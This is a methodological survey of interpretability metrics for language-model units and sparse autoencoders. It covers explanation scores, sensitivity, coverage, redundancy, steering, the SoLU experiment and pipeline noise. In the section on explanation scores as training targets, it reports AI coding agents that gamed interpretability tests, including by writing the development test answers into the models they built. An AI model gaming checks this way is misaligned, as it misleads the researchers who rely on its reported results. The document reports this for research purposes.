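The usual evidence that a model has become more interpretable is a higher mean explanation score over a sample of units. But the mean can stay the same while the number of well-described units changes. Suppose 100 neurons all score 0.5 before an intervention, and afterwards half score 0.8 and half score 0.2. The mean is still 0.5, but 50 neurons now have good descriptions, when none did before.

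The share of units above a threshold, such as the 0.8 that OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL, would reflect this change. But it also depends on which units are counted, and pipelines usually leave out units that fire too rarely to test. If a further change silenced 40 of the neurons that score 0.2, the sample would shrink to 60 neurons and the share would rise from 50% to 83%, even though no neuron had become more interpretable. The share also increases when a neuron's score rises from 0.79 to 0.81, but not when it rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

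Most evidence on better measures comes from studies that compare SAEs trained on the same unchanged models. These studies show how the measures behave and where they disagree, but a researcher who uses them to evaluate an intervention also has to make sure that the subject model changed and not just the SAE.

### Measures that need no written explanation

An explanation score depends on both the unit and its description, so a unit with a clear pattern can score low if the explainer misses it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests SAE latents without descriptions, using a task called intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five short passages and tries to pick the one that doesn't activate the latent. The other four activate it with similar strength, and the intruder activates other latents. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the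 time.

The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from a very small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top tenth of the latent's activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the researchers' scores and were mostly a little lower, which suggests Claude was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. The choice of judge still matters, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%.

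Across these latents, the human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. A study that switched from detection to intruder detection would therefore rank many units differently. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, in which a small embedding model checks whether a latent's active passages resemble one another more than they resemble inactive ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, probably because the embedding model is not very sensitive to which tokens are active.

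In another version of the task, all five passages activate the latent, but one activates it at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found the odd one out 51% of the time. If each latent stood for a simple yes-or-no property, its weak and strong activations would look alike, and the judge would have to guess, with a 20% chance of being right. Many latents evidently respond to something different, or less clear, when they are weakly active.

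In intruder detection, a judge might find the intruder without understanding what the other four passages share. Those four have marks on the tokens that activate the latent, while the intruder has marks on random tokens, so the judge might simply notice that the intruder's marks look arbitrary. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found a similar problem in fuzzing, where the position of the marks alone can reveal the answer.

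### Sensitivity and specificity

A unit is specific if it fires only on text of a certain kind, and sensitive if it fires on all such text. Someone who reads only the passages that activate a unit learns about its specificity but not its sensitivity. For example, a unit that fires only on harmful requests may still miss most of them, and studying it would then show only how the model handles the few that activate it.

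Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without a written description of the latent, so that a poor description could not lower its score. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and trimmed each to ten tokens on either side of the active token. They then prompted GPT-4.1-mini with these passages to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

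They sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 active passages in 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of the shortened passages. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the explanation score (0.24). Of the 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

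The new texts do not seem to have caused the failures. In a blind test, people compared texts that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. They rated 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the active passages, and gave the same rating to 83% of the active passages included as a control. Only 82 of the high-scoring latents (6%) were insensitive, so a high score usually did go with reasonable sensitivity. But the study excluded four-fifths of latents, including the rarest and those that depend on longer contexts, so its results don't cover them.

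One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a latent for "math" fails to activate on algebra because a more specific "algebra" latent activates instead. SAE training encourages this because it favors using fewer active latents. Larger dictionaries have more room for specific latents, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven SAE designs they tested. Explanation scores tend to rise with dictionary size, so a researcher who used a larger SAE on the modified model could report better explanations even though the latents were less reliable.

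Sensitivity is easy to raise by making a unit fire on more texts. A unit that fires on every text has perfect sensitivity but no specificity, so neither figure means much without the other.

### Coverage

Even if most units have accurate descriptions, those descriptions may account for little of what the model does. Coverage is the share of the model's behavior that the explained units carry. One way to estimate it works like the ablation score, except that the scorer's predictions replace the activations of a whole layer rather than one neuron:

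$$\text{coverage} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{predicted}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The *L* values are the model's prediction losses with the layer's output set to zero, with the predicted activations, and with the layer intact. If these losses are 3.5, 3.1 and 3.0 respectively, coverage is 0.8.

Paulo and Belrose ran such a test in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025). They replaced an MLP with a transcoder, a wider network of rarely active units that imitates the MLP, and had a language model predict each unit's activation from its description. The loss rose about as much as if they had set the output to zero, so coverage was close to zero. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results.

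False alarms could explain this result, just as they cause the low precision on ordinary text. If 50 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents are active on a token, a scorer with a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly mark about 100 others as active.

Coverage of a layer can also rise without the model becoming more interpretable. An intervention might move difficult computation into another layer that nobody has explained, leaving behind simpler computation that the descriptions account for almost entirely.

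A cheaper approach is to give more weight to the units that are most active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define the dominance of latent *i* on input *x* as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

In the median SAE examined, the ten latents that fire most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. Suppose ten latents out of 10,000 supply 30% of the activation and have interpretability scores of 0.4, while the rest score 0.8. The ordinary mean is 0.80, but weighting each latent by its share of the activation gives 0.68.

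Zhang and Wang developed a test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) to see whether dominant latents are harder to explain. A judge model reads a latent's description and three passages that activate the latent weakly, moderately and strongly, then tries to rank the passages by activation. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, so random guessing would score about 17%. They tested latents from more than 600 SAEs and sorted them by average dominance. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

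That gap is small, but it varies with the type of SAE. In the BatchTopK design, accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter of latents and 69.9% for the least dominant, while two other designs showed no significant difference. Where the gap is large, the ordinary mean could rise while the dominant latents became harder to explain. Dominance is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a latent with a small activation can have a large effect on the output.

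### Redundancy and the atomic interpretable unit

Ten units that all respond to baseball would raise the count of well-explained units without adding much understanding. Researchers usually look for redundancy by measuring the cosine similarity between the directions that latents write into the model. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Using a cutoff of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, Zhang and Wang found that latents in the most dominant quarter had a median of 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent across SAEs.

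Near-duplicate latents can escape notice because they fire on different text. In one SAE, a latent that fires on "the" has a similarity of 0.74 with another that fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither was active. Both additions made "aim" more likely by similar amounts, and their overall effects on the output were nearly the same. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. An explainer given only the active passages could write a good description of each latent but would miss their shared effect.

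Non-redundancy is one of five conditions in their definition of a good set of units. They start from the purpose of explaining a model's decisions in terms of concepts, which requires what they call atomic interpretable units, ideally one for each concept. From this they derive the following conditions:

- Non-redundancy: no two units stand for the same concept.
- Completeness: every concept has a unit.
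- Monosemanticity: no unit mixes unrelated concepts.
- No dead units: every unit is sometimes active.
- Sparsity: few units are active on any one input.

The conditions constrain one another. A dictionary with too few units must omit or combine concepts, and one with too many ends up with dead or duplicate units. Sparsity is a separate requirement, because an explanation that lists a thousand active units is unusable even if every unit is clear.

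Nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts, so no one can check the match directly, which is the framework's weak point. Zhang and Wang rely on substitutes, such as reconstruction error for completeness and DAME for monosemanticity. They also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, so they needed no language model as judge there. Dominant latents were again less likely to represent only one concept. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that even a dictionary that met all five conditions could mislead about causes, because later layers may not use a given unit.

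### Smaller circuits

Another sign would be that fewer parts of the model are needed to explain how it performs a given task. A circuit is a set of units and connections that is enough to produce a particular behavior, and a smaller circuit gives a researcher less to work through. Gao and colleagues use circuit size to judge their weight-sparse transformers.

Circuit size depends heavily on which units are counted. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) warned that circuits built from SAE latents can become intractably large when they pass through MLP layers, because each latent typically combines many neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Two researchers could therefore report very different circuit sizes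 for the same task in the same model. Comparing circuit sizes before and after an intervention requires using the same kind of unit, tracing method and standard for how well the circuit performs the task.

A small circuit may also be hard to understand. Twenty polysemantic neurons may be harder to understand than sixty latents with accurate descriptions, and a small circuit for one task provides little evidence about the rest of the model.

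### Usefulness for steering

If people understood a model's units better, they might also be better at controlling the model by steering, which means amplifying a unit's activation to push the output towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's average explanation score with how well its latents steered the model.

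For each SAE, they amplified 100 latents while the model answered instructions. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (*C*), following the instruction (*I*) and being fluent (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. The three models' average scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17.

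Wang and colleagues compared SAEs' explanation scores with their steering performance using Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if two measures rank every pair of SAEs the same way and −1 if they always disagree. The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the higher explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of latents active at once.

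They then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40, but the size of the gain was not clearly related to the explanation score (coefficient −0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. Their data don't fully support this, because they compared explanation scores with the percentage gain in steering, not with the final steering score. An SAE that improves from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 100%, but it still steers much worse than one that gains 50% by improving from 0.3 to 0.45.

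The first result alone shows that an explanation score cannot replace a test of steering. Better steering does not prove better understanding either, because the selection method improved steering without changing any latents or descriptions.

### What happened in the SoLU experiment

In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to build a model whose neurons would be easier to interpret, and then came to doubt their own measure of success. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function in the MLP with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

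$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \cdot \text{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its share, so large values suppress small ones. The list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. The researchers expected this to push features into their own neurons.

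The SoLU model's neurons appeared much clearer, but it performed like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. With a LayerNorm added after the SoLU to rescale its outputs to a standard spread, models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

The blind test covered 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes. The researchers spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from 35% to 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, perhaps because larger models represent concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize.

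The trouble lay in the LayerNorm. Because it undoes any change of scale, it brings back the features that SoLU has shrunk. In fact, the denominator of the softmax, the sum that turns the values into shares, cancels out:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})) = \text{LN}(\mathbf{x} \cdot e^{\mathbf{x}})$$

The denominator changed the pre-LayerNorm activations that were inspected, but not what the model passed to later layers. The researchers suspected that the model had two tiers of features, a clear one aligned with neurons and a hidden one spread across many small activations.

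One of the researchers looked for the hidden tier in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description, using the neuron's activations before and after the LayerNorm. Many more of the weakly activating passages were unrelated to the description after the LayerNorm than before it. This evidence is suggestive, because he examined only one neuron this way and did not sort the passages blind. It fits the loss in performance, which appeared when the model could not use small activations and went away when it could.

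Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU a net gain because they understood many more neurons than before, especially in the first layer. But they warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood every feature. In a note added later, they wrote that the strongest activations are a poor guide to the rest, at least once researchers try to make those activations clear, and that the measure is therefore "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments".

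### Explanation scores as training targets

The SoLU researchers chose an activation function on theoretical grounds and measured the result only afterwards. Even so, they obtained a large improvement on a measure that could not detect the features they may have hidden. Training a model directly to get high explanation scores would search far more thoroughly for such gaps in the measure.

A model's score can rise without the model becoming easier to understand. Strong activations could stay clear while everything else moves into weak ones, as may have happened with SoLU. Difficult computation could also move to a part of the network that isn't scored, or more neurons could respond to single words, which would make those neurons easy to describe. Token entropy, which measures how widely a unit's activations are spread over different tokens, could help to reveal that last change.

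*Agentic-imodels* (2026) provides direct evidence of this kind of gaming in simpler models. AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote small predictive models to make them both accurate and easy for a language model to interpret. Some of the resulting models scored well on the interpretability tests used during development but much worse on tests held back until the end. Some had the answers to the development tests written into the text that represented the model. Answers cannot be written into a neural network in quite this way, but once a network has been optimized for a score, a high score is likewise no longer good evidence of the property it was meant to measure.

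### Using several measures together

A model is less likely to appear falsely interpretable on several measures than on one. SoLU might not have looked so successful if the researchers had sampled passages across the whole range of activation, or scored the activations after the LayerNorm. A coverage test could also have revealed the hidden features, since descriptions of the visible ones would not have been enough to reproduce the layer's output. Duplicates raise the number of clear units but fail a redundancy test, and units that fire on everything gain sensitivity but lose specificity. The measures should also include prediction loss because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could always make a model interpretable by replacing it with a linear regression.

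This reply works only if the measures fail in different ways. Intruder detection, DAME and most explanation scores all depend on a language model's judgement, so a weakness in the judge could inflate all of them. Each measure also needs to be valid on its own. In SAEs for image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another, or with an automated explanation score that agreed with people's judgements. Measures that do not correlate may reflect different aspects of interpretability, or some of them may not measure interpretability at all.

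There is also no obvious way to combine the measures into one number. Van der Ben and colleagues cite the conclusion of earlier benchmark work that the choice of metric has to depend on the researcher's priorities. An intervention that improves explanation scores but worsens sensitivity may suit someone who wants to browse a model's concepts, but not someone who wants to detect every harmful request. Researchers can at least choose their measures before seeing the results, and keep some of them out of training and design decisions as an independent check.

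| Measure | What an improvement would mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean explanation score | Descriptions predict the average unit's activity better | A stronger explainer or scorer, or easier test passages |
| Share of units above a threshold | More units have a good description | Units that were hard to explain fell silent and left the sample |
| Intruder detection | The passages that activate a unit have more in common | A stronger judge, or clues in the markings |
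| Sensitivity | Units fire more reliably on the text they appear to represent | Units fire on more text of every kind, or the SAE is smaller |
| Coverage | Descriptions account for more of a layer's work | A stronger scorer, or difficult computation moved to another layer |
| Lower redundancy | Fewer units share a concept | A smaller dictionary, or units that merge unrelated concepts |
| Smaller circuits | A task involves fewer parts | A different choice of units or tracing method |
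| Steering score | Amplifying a unit has the intended effect more often | Better selection of units or of the amplification strength |

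## How should two versions of a model be compared?

Explanation scores depend on pipeline choices and on any SAE that researchers train. A comparison of two versions of a model has to hold these fixed or measure their effects. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come partly from the pipeline or the SAE, and not only from the intervention.

### Fixing the pipeline and sampling the units

Researchers should at least run both versions through the same pipeline, with the same texts, prompts, explainer and scorer. The explainer may still receive different passages for each version, because it is given passages that activate a unit, and an intervention can change which ones do. Researchers can keep the pool of text and the selection rule the same, for example by always taking four passages from each tenth of the activation range. They should also score both versions around the same time, because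 a company may update a scoring model that it offers online.

Researchers should draw the units at random, before they see any scores. If they pick the units that scored worst in the original model and score them again after the intervention, the average will probably rise even if the intervention did nothing, because some of those units scored badly by chance.

### Controls and training seeds

A model trained under a new constraint may predict text less well, and a weaker model may be easier to describe simply because it has learned less. Researchers can check for this by comparing the altered model with a control matched for loss, an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Korznikov and colleagues used such a control for their Sparse Transformer. Researchers also need a control matched for width, the number of neurons per layer, because a wider layer has more room to give each feature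 its own neuron.

A single control model often cannot match both the loss and the width of the constrained model. Suppose a constrained model needs 4,000 neurons per layer to match the loss of an ordinary model with 1,000. An ordinary model with 4,000 neurons per layer would have a lower loss, so the researchers need two ordinary models, one of each width. If the constrained model scores higher on interpretability than both, neither its loss nor its width is enough to explain the gain.

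Fine-tuning doesn't change the model's width, but any further training may alter its units. A suitable control is the original model trained for the same number of extra steps on its original training data. Changes that also appear in this control are not specific to the fine-tuning data.

Two models trained in the same way from different random starting weights will get somewhat different scores. With one training run per version, a researcher cannot tell whether a gap of 0.03 between versions is larger than the usual gap between two runs of the same version. A claim about a training method therefore needs several runs of each version, each with a different random seed. One run of each is enough to compare two particular finished models, but the result doesn't show what the method would do if training were repeated.

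### Neurons or a refitted dictionary

Researchers also have to choose which units to compare. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no separate training that could add differences of its own. After fine-tuning, researchers can also compare each neuron with the one in the same position in the original model, since its weights started from that neuron's weights. Neurons can't be matched by position in models trained from different starting weights, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers can only compare averages or distributions of scores.

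SAE latents usually score higher than neurons, but if researchers train a new SAE on each version, they are comparing two SAEs as well as two models.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how much SAEs can differ when the subject model stays the same in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of four designs on three language models, using activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched latents by finding the one-to-one pairing between the two dictionaries with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires, and the decoder directions, which the latent adds to the reconstruction.

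A latent meets the loose criterion for a match if both pairings give it the same partner. The strict criterion also requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 67% of latents from the 5-million-token SAE met the loose criterion, but only 2% met the strict one. At 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. Another design reached 85% and 47% at 50 million tokens.

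Latents that match only loosely can respond to very different things. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of pairs that met the loose criterion. In a pair with moderate similarity, the explainer described one latent as responding to medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other as responding to mathematical expressions and code. Only in the very similar pair did both latents get the same description, comparative adjectives and adverbs. Both SAEs were trained on the same model. If the second had been trained on a fine-tuned version, a researcher might have unjustifiably concluded that fine-tuning had turned a medical latent into a mathematical one.

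A low match rate between two versions is therefore weak evidence of change. Ghosh and colleagues trained their reference SAE on at least ten times as much data as the SAEs they compared with it, which may have lowered the match rates they report. But match rates can be low even when the data is the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds share only about 30% of their latents. Researchers can use this kind of disagreement as a baseline by training two SAEs on the original model and one on the altered model, all with the same settings. If 30% of latents match between the two SAEs from the original model, a match rate of 28% across versions is little sign of change, while 10% would be a much stronger sign.

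Collecting more data would not guarantee a match either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on all of the data and on a random part of it converge to the same dictionary if four conditions hold:

- Both have the same training objective on the same distribution of activations.
- The average loss on the sample approaches the true average as the sample grows.
- Training finds the best solution for the sample.
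- Only one dictionary is best, apart from the order of its latents.

Two versions of a model produce different activations, which breaks the first condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The last condition may fail even for a single model. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that the latents that vary with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in similar low-dimensional regions from one seed to the next. The SAEs seem to divide the same region into different latents.

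The SAE's training data can also affect explanation scores. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on random samples of activations with SAEs trained on activations chosen to be as far apart as possible, a method that favours unusually large activation vectors. The SAEs trained on spread-out samples had higher explanation scores in 79% of matched comparisons, although they generally reconstructed activations less well. The same models therefore appeared more interpretable because of how the training data was chosen.

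The explanation score also doesn't measure how accurately a refitted SAE describes its model. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that its latents wrote the wrong directions into the reconstruction. The average explanation score stayed at 0.790, because it depends only on when latents fire. A study that refits SAEs therefore needs to report reconstruction error for each version of the model, and to use the same dictionary size and number of active latents for both.

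Researchers can avoid matching latents by applying the original model's SAE to both versions and comparing each latent with itself. However, this SAE was not trained on the altered model's activations and may have no latent for something the intervention added. If it reconstructs the altered model's activations less accurately than the original model's, a drop in scores may come from the worse reconstruction.

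### Silent units and frequent units

Researchers can score only the units that fire on their corpus, so an intervention may change which units a study covers. In their study of pipeline choices, van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 latents for Pythia-160M, a small research model. On the Pile, 258 fired at least once above a small threshold, compared with 215 on Wikipedia, and only 190 fired on all four corpora they tested. For Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model, they had to sample 2,000 latents to get about 250 active ones.

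If more units are silent in one version than in the other, the average scores cover sets of units that aren't comparable. A study should therefore report the number of silent units in each version alongside the scores. When each neuron has a natural counterpart in the other version, the study can also report the average for neurons active in both. This second average excludes neurons that the intervention silenced, which may be part of its effect.

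How often the active units fire also affects how easy they are to test. A unit that fires only on Arabic script is easy to test against random passages, because few of them contain any Arabic. A unit that fires on half of all tokens is much harder to test. If its activity on each token were independent, only about one 32-token passage in four billion would contain no activation. Activity in real text isn't independent, but the few inactive passages might still look much like the active ones.

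An intervention could raise the average score just by making units fire less often. Suppose units that fire rarely score 0.85, units that fire often score 0.65, and half of the original model's units fire rarely, for an average of 0.75. If 80% fire rarely after the intervention, the average rises to 0.81, even though neither kind has become easier to describe. Comparing units that fire about equally often would show no change in score.

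Another approach is to weight each unit's score $F_i$ by the share of tokens $p_i$ on which it fires:

$$F_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i F_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Weighting each unit's score by how often the unit fires makes the average describe a typical activation rather than a typical unit. Suppose 99 units each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one unit fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.896, but the weighted average is 0.57 because the frequent unit accounts for about five-sixths of the activations.

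Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, found that weighting scores by how often each unit fires could reverse a result. They built transcoders whose units could only be on or off, to remove the weak activations that often make a unit hard to describe. On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the binary units matched or beat ordinary ones on unweighted fuzzing scores but often scored lower after weighting. Some binary units had no apparent meaning yet fired very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, whereas no unit in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%. The researchers suspect that these units carry the information formerly held in weak activations.

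On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, weighting did not reverse the result. The binary units scored 0.88 on fuzzing against 0.78 for ordinary ones before weighting, and 0.80 against 0.66 after, though these figures come from a single training run. A weighted average can also depend heavily on a few units, as in the example above, where one unit out of 100 decides the result. Reporting both averages is safer than replacing one with the other.

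### How much pipeline choices affect scores

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much explanation scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the subject model. They scored SAE latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and varied four parts of the pipeline one at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
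- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated each latent most.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

To summarise how consistently a score separates one latent from another, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

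The between-latent variance measures stable differences among latents, and the within-latent variance measures how much one latent's score changes when the pipeline changes. If latents differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 and each latent's score moves with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the ICC is 0.5. By convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

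On Pythia, rewording the description made little difference, with an ICC of 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection. Changing the explainer lowered these to 0.57 and 0.75. With a different corpus they were 0.03 and 0.15, and with a different draw they were −0.02 and 0.18. The estimate of −0.02 means that the study found no stable differences between latents.

Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a latent can respond to one thing in code and another in encyclopedia articles. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, both general web text. Differences between corpora also can't explain the variation between draws. One Pythia latent received five nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations, one for each draw, yet its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. The researchers conclude that the noise came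 from the test passages rather than the descriptions.

Low reliability is another reason to sample units at random. In a pool of 250 latents, the ten with the highest simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with the top ten on another no more than two random sets of ten would, which is 0.4 latents on average. With an ICC of 0.18, a latent that scores 0.10 above average on one draw can be expected to score only about 0.02 above average on the next.

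Part of the unreliability comes from small tests. With ten active and ten inactive passages, a single answer changes a latent's detection score by 0.05. In the draw experiment, the latents' detection scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06, about the value of one answer. Fuzzing had an ICC below 0.3 even when only the wording changed, but its averages were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. A test cannot separate latents reliably when nearly all of them score near chance, so the low ICC may not apply to pipelines where fuzzing works better.

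Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each choice, and added SAE design as a fifth source by comparing standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The table gives percentages for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
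| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

In every row, the four pipeline choices together far outweigh the SAE design. The exact shares are less certain, because the study did not test every combination of choices and the shares depend on which options it included. For example, the corpus would probably have mattered less if the study had left out computer code. The five shares in each row add up to about 100%, so they compare these sources only with one another and leave out stable differences between latents.

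The design can have a detectable effect even if its share is small. With the pipeline held fixed, the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.60 for the Matryoshka SAE to 0.76 for the standard one. That gap is about three to five standard errors, depending on how many latents each average covers. The average for a single SAE also varied with the corpus, from 0.567 on computer code to 0.705 on the Pile. Two studies that used different corpora could therefore report a gap of 0.14 between identical SAEs, almost as large as the gap between the two designs.

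The ranking of the designs also changed with the model and the scoring method. The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest average simulation score on Pythia but the highest on Apertus, and on Pythia it had the highest average detection score. The Apertus SAEs differed in more than their design. The BatchTopK SAE had about 160 latents active at a time, compared with roughly 4,000 in the standard one, and the three were trained for 140,000 to 300,000 steps. Without matched controls, one cannot attribute the differences in their scores to the design alone.

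These comparisons all involve SAEs for unchanged subject models. They show how much noise the pipeline can add, but an intervention on the subject model could have a larger or smaller effect than a change in SAE design.

### What a paired design cancels

Much of this noise is less harmful when both versions go through the same pipeline, because a choice that raises or lowers both scores equally drops out of the difference. The average simulation scores in the draw experiment illustrate this, even though the two models are unrelated:

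| Draw | Pythia | Apertus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.004 |

Scoring Pythia on draw 3 and Apertus on draw 5 would give a gap of 0.65, but within a draw the gap is never more than 0.07. The averages may move together because the draws used the same random seeds for both models, which would select passages from the same places in each latent's ranking.

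The ICC for draws counts a shift shared by all latents as noise, so it overstates the problem for a paired comparison. Still, the difference varies from about zero to 0.07 across the five draws, so a researcher who used a single draw might report a clear gap or none. Repeating the whole comparison on several draws and averaging the differences would give a steadier estimate.

Pairing does not cancel effects that differ between the versions. If fine-tuning on contracts makes some neurons respond to legal language, a corpus full of court rulings will affect the fine-tuned model's scores more than the original's, even though both models are scored on the same text. A difference that has the same sign on several dissimilar corpora is more convincing than one measured on a single corpus.

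### Repeatable scores that cannot separate similar versions

Chanin audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs that includes a detection-style explanation score. He scored one SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, with a different random seed and a new sample of 1,000 latents each time. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation *s* of only 0.004. To judge whether two SAEs with one score each really differ, he derives a threshold at the 5% level:

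$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both scores are noisy, and the *t* value of 2.78 accounts for the uncertainty in estimating *s* from only five runs. The threshold for the explanation score is about 0.016.

The results of van der Ben and colleagues partly agree with this. Their average detection score for Pythia also stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across draws, while the scores of individual latents varied widely. Averaging over many latents removes most of that noise for detection, but the simulation averages still varied.

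A repeatable score may still fail to distinguish one SAE from another. Chanin trained four slightly different variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three seeds, and scored them at ten points during training. He then separated the differences in score due to the variant from those due to the seed and the point in training. He could confidently distinguish the differences between variants from chance on only 7 of 34 measures, and the explanation score was not one of them. On several other measures, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds.

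The variants may have been about equally interpretable, in which case the explanation score didn't miss a difference between them. But different measures give nearly unrelated rankings of SAEs this similar. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of SAEs that differed more.

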